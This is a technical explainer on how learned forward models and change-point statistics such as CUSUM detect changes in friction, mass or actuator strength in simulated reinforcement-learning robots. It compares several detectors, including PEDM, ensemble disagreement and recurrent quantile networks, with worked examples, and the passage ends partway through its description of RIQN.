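# How large a change in friction, mass or actuators must be before a learned dynamics model detects it

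## What changes in the physics, and what does a forward model score?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, adjusting it to collect more of a numerical reward. For robots, much of this training happens in simulation, and the physics can change afterwards, such as when a joint wears, a load shifts or a motor loses strength. The controller keeps issuing commands regardless. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) describes such systems as failing silently.

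One remedy is to run a second neural network, called a forward model, beside the controller. It learns from normal operation to predict the body's next state, and a monitor raises an alarm when the predictions become inaccurate. Whether a heavier limb or a weaker motor triggers the alarm depends partly on the equations of motion and partly on how engineers build the monitor.

### One task in detail

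HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane. The state describes the body at each moment with 17 numbers, which are heights, angles and their rates of change, plus the forward speed (Farama Foundation, *Half Cheetah*). The action is six numbers between −1 and 1, one torque for each driven joint in the thighs, shins and feet. A step lasts 0.05 seconds and an episode 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds of simulated time. The reward at each step is the forward speed minus a tenth of the sum of the squared torques, so a cheetah running at 5 metres per second with all six torques at 0.5 gets a reward of 5 − 0.15 = 4.85.

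The policy π maps a state to an action. The transition function f describes the physics by mapping the current state and action to the next state, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ). The return is the sum of an episode's rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Without discounting, 1,000 steps with a reward of 4.85 each give a return of 4,850.

After training, engineers usually freeze the policy, meaning they stop adjusting its weights. It then computes the same action from the same state whatever has happened to the body. Haider and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and carry it to a target, froze the policy, and made the box twenty times as heavy. The arm succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes with the normal box and 82 with the heavy one. Episodes in which it dropped the box badly enough to count as a safety failure rose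 from none to 30.

The cheetah's state doesn't include its mass or the friction of the floor. This isn't a problem while both stay constant, because every transition already reflects them. If either changes, the same state and action lead to a different next state, which a forward model can detect as a prediction error.

### Where mass, friction, gravity and motor strength enter

The simplest body with all four quantities is a pendulum with a motor at its pivot. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, gives its equation of motion, which reads, with letters in place of the usual dots for derivatives:

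m l² α + b ω + m g l sin θ = u

Here θ is the angle from the hanging position, ω the angular velocity and α the angular acceleration. A mass m sits at the end of a rod of length l, b is the friction coefficient of the joint, g is gravity, and u is the torque that the motor delivers. A policy commands a number a, and the actuator gain k turns it into torque, so u = k a. Solving for the acceleration gives:

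α = (k a − b ω) / (m l²) − (g / l) sin θ

Each parameter affects the motion differently. A change of gain matters only while the policy commands some torque, and a change of joint friction matters only while the joint moves. A change of gravity has no effect while the pendulum hangs straight down. Mass cancels from the gravity term and only divides motor torque and friction, so a heavier pendulum accelerates less in response to its motor but falls just as fast. If friction is negligible, doubling the mass has the same effect on the motion as halving the gain. A forward model that receives only states and commands could then detect the change, but its errors would not show which of the two had occurred.

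A running robot obeys a larger version of the same equation. The *Computation* chapter of the manual for MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, writes it as M v̇ + c = τ + Jᵀf. Here M is a matrix of inertias, v̇ is the vector of joint accelerations, and c combines gravity and the forces that arise from rotation. The applied forces τ include joint damping and the forces from the motors, each of which has its own gain parameter. Jᵀf represents contact forces, including those between foot and floor. A change in "friction" can therefore mean a change in joint damping, which acts whenever a joint turns, or in floor friction, which acts only while a foot touches the ground.

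Some experiments alter none of these parameters directly. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark released in July, uses dynamics scaling. It multiplies every change of state by 1 + 1.5σ and writes the result back into the simulator, with the severity σ running from 0 to 1. The paper presents this as a stand-in for altered mass, friction or gain, but it is a rough one. Doubling every increment is close to letting the simulation run for twice as long between decisions, which also doubles the distance a body coasts and the speed it gains in falling. No change of mass does that to the pendulum. A detection threshold in σ therefore does not convert into kilograms or a percentage of motor strength.

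### The policy keeps acting

Unlike an image classifier, a controller partly determines its own inputs, because each action affects the states that follow. If the pendulum's motor loses a fifth of its strength, the joint lags behind its usual path and the policy responds with a different command. A few steps later, both the states and the commands may be ones that rarely occurred in normal operation, or the policy may correct so well that the motion looks almost normal.

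*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of out-of-distribution cases. In state-based cases, the agent reaches a state that it met too rarely in training. In environment-based cases, the transition function itself differs. A change in friction is environment-based from the first step, but it can soon push the body into unfamiliar states as well, so a forward model's errors may grow for both reasons.

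A forward model's score also depends on which action the log records, because when an actuator fails, the body executes something other than the policy's command. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) give their detectors only the commanded action because an ordinary log would not show the fault. The forward model then predicts the effect of the command, and the gap between that prediction and the observed motion is the evidence of a fault.

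### From nominal runs to an alarm

Building a detector starts with recording states and actions from nominal runs, in which the frozen policy operates in the unchanged environment. The amount of data varies widely. Danesh and Fern (2021) recorded 10,000 runs for each task in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, while Mittag and colleagues fitted their detectors on 30 episodes per policy in the November 2026 study.

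A forward model is usually a network f̂ that takes the state and action and predicts the next state, or equivalently the change of state. Training fits its predictions to the nominal data. Danesh and Fern instead predict from past observations, without the actions.

During operation, the monitor subtracts the predicted next state from the observed one at every step. The difference is the residual, eₜ = sₜ₊₁ − f̂(sₜ, aₜ). For example, a pendulum with a 1-kilogram mass on a 1-metre rod hangs at rest, and its motor is commanded to deliver 1 newton-metre of torque. After 0.05 seconds, its angular velocity should be about 0.05 radians per second. If the motor delivers only 80% of the commanded torque, the velocity is 0.04, and an accurate forward model gives a residual of −0.01 in that coordinate. The detector combines the residuals of all coordinates into one anomaly score, such as the squared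 length of the residual vector. Some detectors use other formulas, and one common type scores only the disagreement among several networks.

A detector raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold. Since nobody knows in advance which fault will occur, engineers set the threshold on nominal runs that they kept out of the fitting. Reusing the fitting data would make normal errors look too small. Haider and colleagues used the 99th percentile of the held-out scores, so about 1 normal step in 100 exceeds the threshold. Mittag and colleagues used the 95th percentile, with separate episodes for fitting, setting the threshold and testing. For one detector in the July benchmark, they used the highest held-out score, which nearly rules out false alarms but means that only a very large residual will trigger the detector.

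A detector can raise the alarm at the first score above the threshold or only after evidence builds up. Danesh and Fern took the second approach with CUSUM, a rule that adds up excess scores over time and raises the alarm based on their sum.

To test the result, experimenters need runs in which the physics changes at a known step, called the onset. Danesh and Fern began each test run with normal physics and altered it at a random moment. They chose changes that would not make the robot fall immediately, because a fall is trivial to detect and detecting it then is too late to be useful. In both 2026 studies, the onset is a third of the way through the episode.

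### Noise and ignorance

Large residuals also occur when the physics has not changed. If random gusts of wind push the pendulum, no network can predict the next state exactly, however much data it was trained on. This aleatoric uncertainty limits how small the average residual can get. A forward model also makes errors where it had too few training examples, such as at a joint angle the policy rarely visits. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data would reduce it.

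Randomness in the environment and ignorance in the model need different treatment. A model that predicts a whole distribution of next states can learn that wide scatter is normal in some situations, so a residual within that scatter need not be treated as suspicious. Danesh and Fern chose a recurrent quantile network for this reason. To account for the model's ignorance, they trained five networks from different starting points, because the networks' predictions tend to diverge more where training data are scarce.

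Neither measure shows why a residual is large. Mittag and colleagues point out that a large residual may come from an abnormal transition or merely from one that is hard to predict, and a foot striking the ground is a plausible example of the latter. Many simulators also make a detector look better than it is, because they are deterministic and the forward model faces no random scatter. Mittag and colleagues therefore added a small random disturbance to both the normal and altered runs of their MuJoCo tasks.

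### Four ways to count success

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, and computing it requires no threshold. Suppose three anomalous steps score 3, 5 and 8, and three normal steps score 1, 2 and 4. The anomalous step scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, all except 3 against 4, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

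FPR95 is the fraction of normal steps a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalous steps. With 100 anomalous steps, the threshold must be low enough to flag 95 of them. If it also flags 34 of 200 normal steps, the FPR95 is 34/200 = 0.17. A detector that cannot tell normal steps from anomalous ones scores about 0.95, because it has to flag about 95% of all steps to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. Setting the threshold requires labelled anomalous data, which an operator in the field does not have.

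The false-alarm rate is the share of normal steps that raise an alarm at the threshold the detector would use in practice. If 50 of 1,000 normal steps raise an alarm, the rate is 0.05. HalfCheetah takes 20 steps a second, so that rate means one false alarm per second on average. In the November 2026 tests, Mittag and colleagues measured rates close to 0.05 for almost every detector, as expected with a threshold at the 95th percentile. Danesh and Fern reported rates of around 0.1 in 2021 and considered them orders of magnitude too high for practical use.

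Detection delay is the number of steps from the onset of a change to the first alarm after it. If a motor weakens at step 166 and the alarm sounds at step 178, the delay is 12 steps, or 0.6 seconds at HalfCheetah's step length. When no alarm sounds, both 2026 studies record the delay as the number of steps left in the episode. For the same motor fault in a 500-step episode, that would be 334 steps, so an average delay can mix prompt alarms with misses.

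The four numbers can give conflicting results, and a detector can do well on some of them for reasons other than detecting the fault. For example, a score that drifts upward during every normal episode will separate late steps from early ones even if the physics never changes.

### The test bodies and their simulators

Most of the evidence comes from eight standard tasks. The number in each cell below is the size of the observation the detector receives.

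| Task | Body | Danesh and Fern, 2021 | Mittag and colleagues, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | cart balancing a pole | 4, classic control | not used |
| Acrobot | two-link pendulum | 6, classic control | 6, classic control |
| LunarLander | landing craft with three engines | 8, classic control | 8, classic control |
| Hopper | one-legged hopper | 15, Bullet | not used |
| HalfCheetah | planar runner | 17, Bullet | 17, MuJoCo |
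| Walker2D | planar two-legged walker | 22, Bullet | not used |
| Ant | four-legged walker | 28, Bullet | 27, MuJoCo |
| Humanoid | two-legged body with arms | not used | 45, MuJoCo |

Bullet and MuJoCo are different physics engines, and tasks with the same name can have different bodies in each, as the two versions of Ant do. A threshold measured on HalfCheetah in one engine may therefore not hold in the other. Experimenters also choose some of what the observation includes. Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* specifies 348 numbers by default, while Mittag and colleagues used 45.

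The experiments also differ in what they change and how many policies they test. Danesh and Fern altered lengths and masses in CartPole and Acrobot, engine power in LunarLander and motor power in the four Bullet robots, with a single trained policy for each task. The July 2026 benchmark covers only LunarLander, also with one policy. The November study has ten policies per task, so its averages depend much less on any one controller, and it adds a simple video game to the physical tasks. However, Mittag and colleagues had to drop dynamics scaling on HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid because strong scaling made the simulation numerically unstable. Their MuJoCo results therefore include a jammed actuator but no stand-in for a change in mass or friction.

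## How large a change should be visible in principle, and after how many steps?

Whether a forward model can detect a heavier body or a weaker motor depends on how far the change shifts the residuals relative to their normal variation. Both quantities are easy to calculate for a single mass that a motor pushes along a line. This example leaves out limbs and contacts but gives a baseline for judging detectors on simulated robots.

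### The signal in one step

The velocity v of the mass changes from one step to the next according to

v′ = v + Δt (k u − c v) / m

where m is the mass, u the command, k the actuator gain, c the friction coefficient and Δt the length of a step. Suppose that k, u and m all equal 1, that there is no friction, and that a step lasts 0.05 seconds, as in HalfCheetah. Each step then adds 0.05 metres per second. The forward model has learned this increment exactly, but noise scatters the residuals around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01.

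If the mass rises by 10%, each step adds only 0.05/1.1 = 0.0455, so the average residual moves from zero to about −0.0045, which is 0.45 standard deviations below zero. A 20% rise moves it to −0.0083, or 0.83 standard deviations below zero.

Neither change can be detected reliably from a single step. With normally distributed noise, single residuals give an AUROC of 0.63 for the 10% rise and 0.72 for the 20% rise, even if the detector tests specifically for a negative shift. Limiting false alarms to one per 1,000 steps requires a threshold 3.09 standard deviations below zero. On average, a residual first crosses that threshold 238 steps after the 10% rise and 83 steps after the 20% rise.

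A threshold that only 5% of normal residuals cross would cut the delay in detecting the 10% rise to about 9 steps, but it would also produce a false alarm every 20 steps on average. *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2013), a survey of the statistical theory, describes this trade-off between false detections and delay as the basic one.

### Adding up the evidence

A detector can do better by combining many weak residuals. The CUSUM rule, which Page proposed in 1954, does this with a running sum. *Change Detection Algorithms*, a chapter of the standard textbook on the subject, derives it from the log-likelihood ratio. This is the logarithm of how many times more probable a residual is under the changed physics than under the normal physics. If the change shifts the average residual by δ and the noise has standard deviation σ, a residual e contributes

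s = (δ/σ²)(e − δ/2)

The running sum g starts at zero and follows

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + sₜ)

with an alarm when g reaches a threshold h. Resetting negative sums to zero means that a long period of normal operation can't build up a deficit that later evidence would have to overcome.

For the 10% rise in mass, δ is −0.0045. Residuals of −0.012, 0.003 and −0.009 contribute 0.44, −0.24 and 0.31, so the sum starts at 0, rises to 0.44, falls to 0.20 and rises to 0.51. The average contribution is −K before the change, so the sum keeps returning to zero, and +K after it, so the sum climbs. Here K = δ²/2σ² is the information per step (also called the Kullback information). It equals 0.103 for the 10% rise and 0.347 for the 20% rise.

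The delay rule follows from two facts that Basseville and Nikiforov (1993), in *Detection of Abrupt Changes*, the textbook in question, build on. With threshold h, the average time between false alarms is at least eʰ steps, so h = ln T is enough to guarantee an average of T steps. After the change, the sum climbs by K per step and needs about h/K steps to reach the threshold. The delay is therefore roughly

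delay ≈ ln T / K

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, proved that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal. As the average time between false alarms, T, grows, no other detector with the same T has a shorter delay to first order. Delay here means the average delay in the worst case, which for CUSUM is a change that occurs when the sum is zero.

With one false alarm per 1,000 steps (every 50 seconds in this example), ln T is 6.91, and the rule gives a delay of 67 steps (3.3 seconds) for the 10% rise and 20 steps (1 second) for the 20% rise. Allowing only one false alarm per million steps (every 14 hours) doubles ln T and therefore both delays.

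These figures are too high for such a short interval between false alarms, because the guarantee of eʰ steps is conservative and a lower threshold would suffice. The last column of the table uses a finer approximation by Siegmund, which Basseville and Nikiforov also give and which closely matched their numerical solutions.

| Rise in mass | Shift of the residual, in standard deviations | Information per step | Delay by ln T / K | Delay by Siegmund's approximation |
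|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.24 | 0.028 | 244 steps | 89 steps |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.103 | 67 steps | 36 steps |
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.347 | 20 steps | 14 steps |
| 50% | 1.67 | 1.389 | 5 steps | 4 steps |

Information depends on the square of the shift, so halving a small change cuts the information to about a quarter and roughly quadruples the delay. Reducing a mass change from 10% to 5% multiplies the delay by 3.6 instead of 4, because acceleration depends on 1/m and so isn't quite proportional to the change in mass. By Siegmund's approximation, the factor is only 2.5 at T = 1,000, and it gets closer to four as false alarms become rarer. There is no sharp minimum size for a detectable change, but smaller changes take longer to detect, so the useful limit is the size at which the alarm comes too late.

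### Squares, extra coordinates and model error

Many detectors square the residuals before combining them, which discards their sign. Divided by the noise variance, a normal squared residual has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The 10% rise in mass lifts the mean to 1.21, a shift of 0.15 standard deviations instead of 0.45. This reduces the information per step about tenfold, from 0.103 to roughly 0.011. The shift grows with the square of the change, so halving a small change multiplies the delay by about 16 instead of 4.

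Adding the squared residuals of many coordinates can make this worse. If only one of HalfCheetah's 17 coordinates responds to the fault and all are equally noisy, the other 16 add only noise, and the information falls by another factor of 17. A probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), as Mittag and colleagues define it in their July benchmark, also discards the sign of the error, because its score is the smallest squared error among candidate next states sampled from several networks.

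Basseville and Nikiforov show that a detector can handle a shift of known size but unknown sign by summing the signed residuals and then ignoring the sign of the total, rather than squaring each residual. Not knowing the sign adds only about ln 2 / K steps to the delay, or 7 steps for the 10% rise. Summing works for the point mass because the motor always pushes the same way. In a runner, the torques reverse with every stride and a heavier leg lags in both directions, so the residuals would largely cancel out in a plain sum. The detector would have to compare each residual with the shift that the fault should cause under that step's command.

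A real forward model also makes errors. If these behave like independent noise, their variance adds to that of the environment. A model error with a standard deviation of 0.01 doubles the total variance, which doubles the detection delay from 67 to 134 steps. At 0.03, the total variance is ten times that of the environment alone, and the delay is about 670 steps. In a deterministic simulator, the model's errors may be the only noise, so a better forward model lets a detector find smaller changes in the same time.

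### What the body has to be doing

So far, the motor in the example has pushed steadily at u = 1, which makes a change in mass or gain easy to see. At that input, a 10% loss of gain shifts the residual by 0.005, or half a standard deviation, and the rule gives a detection delay of 55 steps. At u = 0.2, the shift is a fifth as large and each step provides a twenty-fifth as much information, so the delay grows to about 1,400 steps.

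The effect of a friction change also depends on speed. If c rises from 0 to 0.1, the residual shifts by half a standard deviation at 1 metre per second but only a twentieth of one at 0.1 metres per second, so the detection delay is 100 times as long at the lower speed. A foot that touches the ground half the time provides at most half as much information about floor friction as one in constant contact.

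A change in mass doesn't show when a body moves at constant speed. The motor force then balances friction, so k u − c v is zero and the acceleration, (k u − c v)/m, is zero for any mass m. Once a controller settles at a target speed, a heavier load therefore can't be detected until the next acceleration. This is more of a problem for wheels, conveyors and arms that hold still than for running robots, which accelerate their limbs constantly.

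Because the signal comes and goes, accumulated information measures a detector's evidence better than elapsed time does. This is the sum of δ²/2σ² over the steps so far, and an alarm becomes possible once it reaches roughly ln T. *Optimality of the CUSUM Procedure* supports this choice by proving that CUSUM remains optimal for a broad class of continuous random processes when delay is measured in accumulated information instead of time.

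The policy determines how quickly information about a change arrives. Sontakke, Iota and colleagues (2021) point out in *GalilAI* that an agent can miss a change entirely if its policy never uses the part of the environment that changed. A detector that only observes cannot prevent this.

Feedback can also mask a fault by compensating for it. Suppose the gain drops to 0.9 and a controller with memory raises its command from 1 to 1.11. The mass then accelerates as before, so a forward model that receives only states shows no error. A model that also receives the command predicts an increment of 0.0556, but the actual increment is 0.05, which leaves a residual of −0.0056. For this model, compensation makes the fault slightly easier to detect. The controller can't compensate if the motor is already at full command.

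Frozen policies without memory leave less room for this kind of masking. They change their command only when the state changes, so a model trained on states alone can learn which command goes with which state. This may be why commands helped only a little when Mittag and colleagues tested the same kind of detector with and without them in November 2026. Adding commands raised the average AUROC by 0.010 and brought the alarm forward by about 6 steps. Mittag and colleagues attribute the small gain to their policies being mostly deterministic. Three of the four fault types behind these averages also altered the recorded observations rather than the physics, so the test provides little evidence about compensation for a weak motor.

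### A weak motor or a heavy load

As with the pendulum, only the ratio k/m matters when there is no friction. A 10% loss of gain and a one-ninth (about 11%) rise in mass both lower this ratio from 1 to 0.9, so they produce identical data. The two faults are equally easy to detect, but no detector can tell them apart, however long it runs.

Friction makes it possible to distinguish a heavier mass from a weaker motor, because a heavier mass also slows down less under friction, while a weaker motor doesn't change the effect of friction. The difference can be small. With c = 0.2 and a speed of 1 metre per second, the two faults lead to increments that differ by only 0.001, a tenth of a standard deviation. The information for telling them apart is then 0.005 per step, compared with 0.125 for detecting the loss of gain at full command, so diagnosis can take 25 times as much data as detection.

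Sontakke and colleagues describe the same confusion in a robot that lifts blocks, where a broken actuator makes a light block seem heavy. To tell the two cases apart, the robot experiments. It selects the training environments most like the new one, such as those with heavy blocks, and searches for actions that would make the new environment behave differently from them. If the results put the new environment in a group of its own, the method classifies it as outside the training distribution. The paper also describes an aircraft that loses an engine. A learned controller might mistake the failure for crosswinds and increase the fuel flow, while an experienced pilot would yaw the aircraft from side to side to test its response.

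Experiments help only if some action would have different results under the two explanations, and no action does for the frictionless mass. A robot arm has more options, such as moving without the block to see whether the arm is still sluggish. But the robot has to interrupt its task to experiment, and it may be doing so with a damaged body.

### Where learned detectors break the rule

The delay rule assumes that the residuals are independent, that their normal distribution is known exactly, and that the size of the change is known. Learned detectors usually violate all three assumptions.

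A network's errors depend on the state, and consecutive states are similar, so an error at one step tends to recur at the next. If the correlation between consecutive residuals is 0.5 and decays geometrically as the steps get further apart, a constant shift provides a third as much information per step as it would with independent residuals. The delay for the 10% rise then goes from 67 to about 200 steps. A threshold that ignores the correlation will also produce too many false alarms, so it is better to set it on complete held-out runs.

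A constant bias in the forward model does more damage than random error because CUSUM adds it up. Suppose the residuals average −0.001, a tenth of the noise, before any change. By Siegmund's approximation, a detector set for the 10% rise and one false alarm per 1,000 steps would then raise one about every 315 steps. If the bias exceeds 0.0023, half the assumed shift, the sum climbs even when nothing has changed, and false alarms become routine. *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* (Mei, 2006) notes that most of the classical theory assumes the pre-change distribution is known, then turns to cases where it is partly unknown.

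The distribution of normal scores may also vary over an episode. In the November tests, Mittag and colleagues found that prediction errors in unchanged runs shift systematically with the phase of the episode. Comparing each score with normal scores from the same time step, rather than with one overall average, shortened their detector's delay by about 16 steps.

The size of a future fault is unknown, and CUSUM is no longer guaranteed to be optimal when the real change differs from the assumed one. The same limit of half the assumed shift applies here. If a detector is set for a 10% rise in mass, its sum will tend back towards zero after a 4% rise, and any alarm will be largely due to chance. Basseville and Nikiforov describe versions of CUSUM that allow for a range of sizes. For the 10% rise, the main term in their extra delay is about 20 steps, which is small compared with the delays added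 by correlated errors or squared scores.

CUSUM can also fail because of its input. It was the second-slowest of fifteen detectors in the November study, but Mittag and colleagues ran it on the state coordinates rather than on residuals. A runner's joint angles vary widely in normal operation, so a rule that adds up departures from their average will accumulate ordinary movement along with any fault.

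Averaging prediction scores worked better. At the middle of five severity levels, a 20-step average raised the AUROC of the authors' own detector from 0.929 to 0.969 but lengthened its detection delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. The faults in that test were large enough to distinguish well from single steps, so averaging could add little and mostly delayed the alarm. The theory predicts a much larger benefit for weak signals. With independent noise, averaging 20 signed residuals would raise the AUROC for a 10% heavier point mass from 0.63 to 0.92.

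## How do ensemble, recurrent and quantile detectors compute their scores?

Two detectors can give the same step very different scores because their networks receive different inputs and their formulas treat the outputs differently. One step of the motor-driven mass from the previous section is enough to compare the detectors.

The mass moves at 100 cm/s under full command. In normal operation, each step adds 5 cm/s on average, with a standard deviation of 1 cm/s due to random disturbances. When the actuator gain drops to 0.6, the motor adds only 3 cm/s. A disturbance takes away 0.5 cm/s, so the monitor measures an increase of 2.5 cm/s. With a healthy motor, the same disturbance would have left an increase of 4.5 cm/s.

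The simplest detector is a single network that predicts the increase from the state and the command. Training minimises the mean squared error over nominal transitions, so the network learns to predict the average increase, which is 5. Its residual is −2.5 for the weak motor and −0.5 for the healthy one, so the squared errors are 6.25 and 0.25.

### PEDM: distance to the nearest sample

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023) introduced PEDM, which combines probabilistic forward models with bootstrapping. Bootstrapping trains each network on its own random sample of the nominal transitions, drawn with replacement, which makes the networks diverge more where data are scarce.

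Each network receives the state and the action. For every coordinate of the next state it outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², which together define a Gaussian. Training such a network normally means minimising the negative log-likelihood of the observed value x. For one coordinate, leaving out a constant, this is

loss = (x − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

The first term penalises an error relative to the predicted spread, σ. The second penalises a wide spread, so the network can't lower its loss by predicting a large variance everywhere. For an error of 2, the loss is 2 with σ = 1, about 1.19 with σ = 2 and 1.51 with σ = 4. The loss is lowest when σ matches the typical size of the error in that situation.

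To score a transition, Mittag and colleagues draw K possible next states from each of the M networks in their July benchmark, measure the squared distance from each sample to the observed next state, and keep the smallest:

zₜ = min over m, k of ‖sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁⁽ᵐ'ᵏ⁾‖²

Suppose three networks each provide two samples for the moving mass, giving increases of 3.6, 5.2, 4.4, 6.0, 4.9 and 5.9. The sample nearest to the observed increase of 2.5 is 3.6, so the score is the squared difference, 1.1² = 1.21.

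This formula gives a low score if even one sample is close to the observation. The score also depends on the number of samples. With 1,000 samples instead of six, there would be more than a 95% chance that at least one landed within 0.1 of the observation, which would bring the score below 0.01. The effect is weaker for a body such as HalfCheetah, where a sample has to be close in 17 coordinates at once. In a deterministic simulator, the networks can learn very small variances. The samples then cluster around each network's mean, and the score approaches the squared error of the best network.

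In 2024, Haider and colleagues defined the score differently, as the distance between prediction and observation, without taking a minimum over samples. With this definition, the weak motor scores 2.5. Results published under the name PEDM may therefore have been computed with different formulas.

### Ensemble disagreement: spread without an observation

Ensemble disagreement also trains several networks on bootstrapped data, but its score is the spread of their predictions:

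zₜ = (1/M) Σₘ ‖ŝₜ₊₁⁽ᵐ⁾ − s̄ₜ₊₁‖²

Here s̄ₜ₊₁ is the average of the M predictions. The July benchmark used this version. In November, Mittag and colleagues used the standard deviation across networks, averaged over the coordinates. The formula needs only one prediction from each network, so ordinary networks trained on squared error are enough.

Neither version uses the observed next state sₜ₊₁. If the three networks predict velocity increases of 4.8, 5.0 and 5.2, the variance is 0.027 and the standard deviation is 0.16, whether the velocity then rises by 4.5, by 2.5 or not at all.

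This detector can therefore miss a changed transition as long as the starting point is familiar. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chobanov, 2023) gives the example of a small grid world where an agent visited every cell during training. If the rules of movement change, the agent's moves lead to different cells, but all of them are still familiar.

The same can happen with the mass if its velocity is its entire state and every nominal run accelerates it from rest to 200 cm/s. With the weak motor, it passes through the same velocities more slowly, and a frozen policy without memory issues the same command at each velocity. Every input to the ensemble is familiar, so the disagreement never rises. A motor that became too strong might push the mass to 220 cm/s, beyond the training data. The three predictions might then spread to 3.9, 5.0 and 6.4, raising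 the variance to 1.05. The detector would then respond, but to the unfamiliar velocity and only after the motor had been faulty for some time.

The November tests fit this account on two physical tasks. When the dynamics were scaled, disagreement had an average AUROC of 0.587 on Acrobot and 0.536 on LunarLander, while PEDM had 0.948 and 0.790. On the video game Breakout, disagreement scored higher, at 0.843 to PEDM's 0.727. A likely reason is that the scaling in Breakout acts on the observations. Stretching the changes between game screens can produce inputs that no real screen would, so the inputs become unfamiliar almost immediately.

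A monitor can compute disagreement before the robot acts, but prediction error only afterwards. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* argues that a detector of perturbed transitions, such as one based on prediction error, cannot identify an unfamiliar state as the cause of its alarm. Disagreement can help an operator narrow down the cause. A large error with low disagreement suggests changed physics or unusual noise in a familiar state.

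### Recurrent networks and the prediction horizon

A recurrent network carries a memory vector h from one step to the next, so its predictions can depend on the whole run so far. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), the update is

hₜ = (1 − gₜ) hₜ₋₁ + gₜ h̃ₜ

The network uses the current input and the old memory to compute the gate g, with entries between 0 and 1, and the proposed new content h̃. An entry of g near 0 keeps the old memory, while an entry near 1 overwrites it with the new content. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) works similarly but has an additional memory cell and separate gates for forgetting, writing and reading.

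Recurrent networks help when a single observation leaves out part of the state. For example, a recurrent network that receives only positions can work out velocities from recent changes in position. Danesh and Fern added a GRU in 2021 partly because a policy can have internal memory that the observations don't show. They trained their simpler recurrent baseline, which outputs one value per coordinate, on mean squared error.

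The prediction horizon Δ is the number of steps between the last observation that the network uses and the one it predicts. To look further than one step ahead, a network can feed its own prediction back in as though it were an observation, and repeat this until it reaches the horizon. This is called autoregressive prediction. The LSTM detector of Haider and colleagues compares a whole predicted sequence of n steps with the observed one:

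score = ‖f(sₜ, hₜ₋₁) − sₜ:ₜ₊ₙ‖

With a healthy motor and no disturbances, the mass would speed up from 100 to 105, 110 and 115 cm/s. With the weak motor, it reaches 103, 106 and 109 cm/s. The errors are 2, 4 and 6 cm/s, and the vector they form has length √56, or about 7.5 cm/s.

The effect of a steady fault accumulates over a longer horizon. After ten steps the mass is 20 cm/s too slow, while independent disturbances have a combined standard deviation of only √10, or about 3.2 cm/s, so the shift has grown from 2 standard deviations to 6.3. But the network's own prediction errors also accumulate, and the first few forecasts after the fault begins cover mostly normal steps. In 2021, Danesh and Fern found little difference overall between horizons of 1, 10 and 20 steps, though one step did slightly better when the dynamics changed. Longer horizons helped mainly with slow sensor drift.

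They also describe Δ as a lower limit on the detection delay. This isn't strictly true, because the score at time t compares the current observation with a forecast from Δ steps earlier, so a violent change could show after a single step. But the full effect of a moderate change takes Δ steps to build up, and their measured delays grew by roughly that amount.

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, object more generally to prediction error because a disturbance that changes slowly may barely alter any single transition. In some of their tests the disturbance follows Yₜ = 0.95 Yₜ₋₁ + εₜ, where ε is fresh noise. Y is typically 3.2 times as large as ε, but it changes at each step by only about the size of ε. If Y corrupts the recorded velocity, a one-step model that starts from the corrupted value and adds the usual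 increase will miss most of the error. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, repeat the objection and replace the forward model with statistics of recent observations. The objection applies less to a multi-step forecast, and less still to an abrupt loss of gain, which leaves a residual at every step where the motor pushes.

### The quantile loss

A network trained on squared error predicts the average next value but not the scatter around it. A Gaussian network also predicts the scatter but assumes the values follow a bell curve. Quantiles describe a distribution without assuming a particular shape. The τ-quantile is the value that a fraction τ of outcomes fall below, so 90% of outcomes fall below the 0.9-quantile.

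A network can learn a quantile by minimising the pinball loss. With e as the observed value minus the predicted quantile, the loss is

ρ(e) = τ e if e ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)|e| if e < 0

For τ = 0.9, a prediction that is 2 too low has a loss of 1.8, while one that is 2 too high has a loss of 0.2. Minimizing the loss therefore raises the prediction until the two kinds of error balance. Raising the prediction by a small amount d reduces the loss by τd for every observation above it and increases it by (1 − τ)d for every observation below it. If F is the fraction of observations below the prediction, the reductions and increases are equal when τ(1 − F) = (1 − τ)F, which means F = τ.

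The slope of the pinball loss jumps at zero. The Huber variant smooths this jump by replacing |e| with e²/(2κ) for errors up to a chosen size κ and with |e| − κ/2 for larger ones. It keeps the weights τ and 1 − τ. With κ = 1 and τ = 0.9, the two errors above have losses of 1.35 and 0.15.

If κ is large compared with the scatter in the data, nearly all errors fall in the squared region, and the rounding keeps the outputs from being true quantiles. For normally distributed data, the output for τ = 0.9 would lie 0.86 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.28, so the network would learn too narrow a distribution.

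### RIQN: samples from a recurrent quantile network

Danesh and Fern's main detector, RIQN, is recurrent and quantile-based, and they run it as an ensemble. It extends the implicit quantile network, which Dabney and colleagues proposed in 2018 to predict the distribution of returns. An implicit quantile network takes the quantile level τ as an additional input, so one network can output any quantile.

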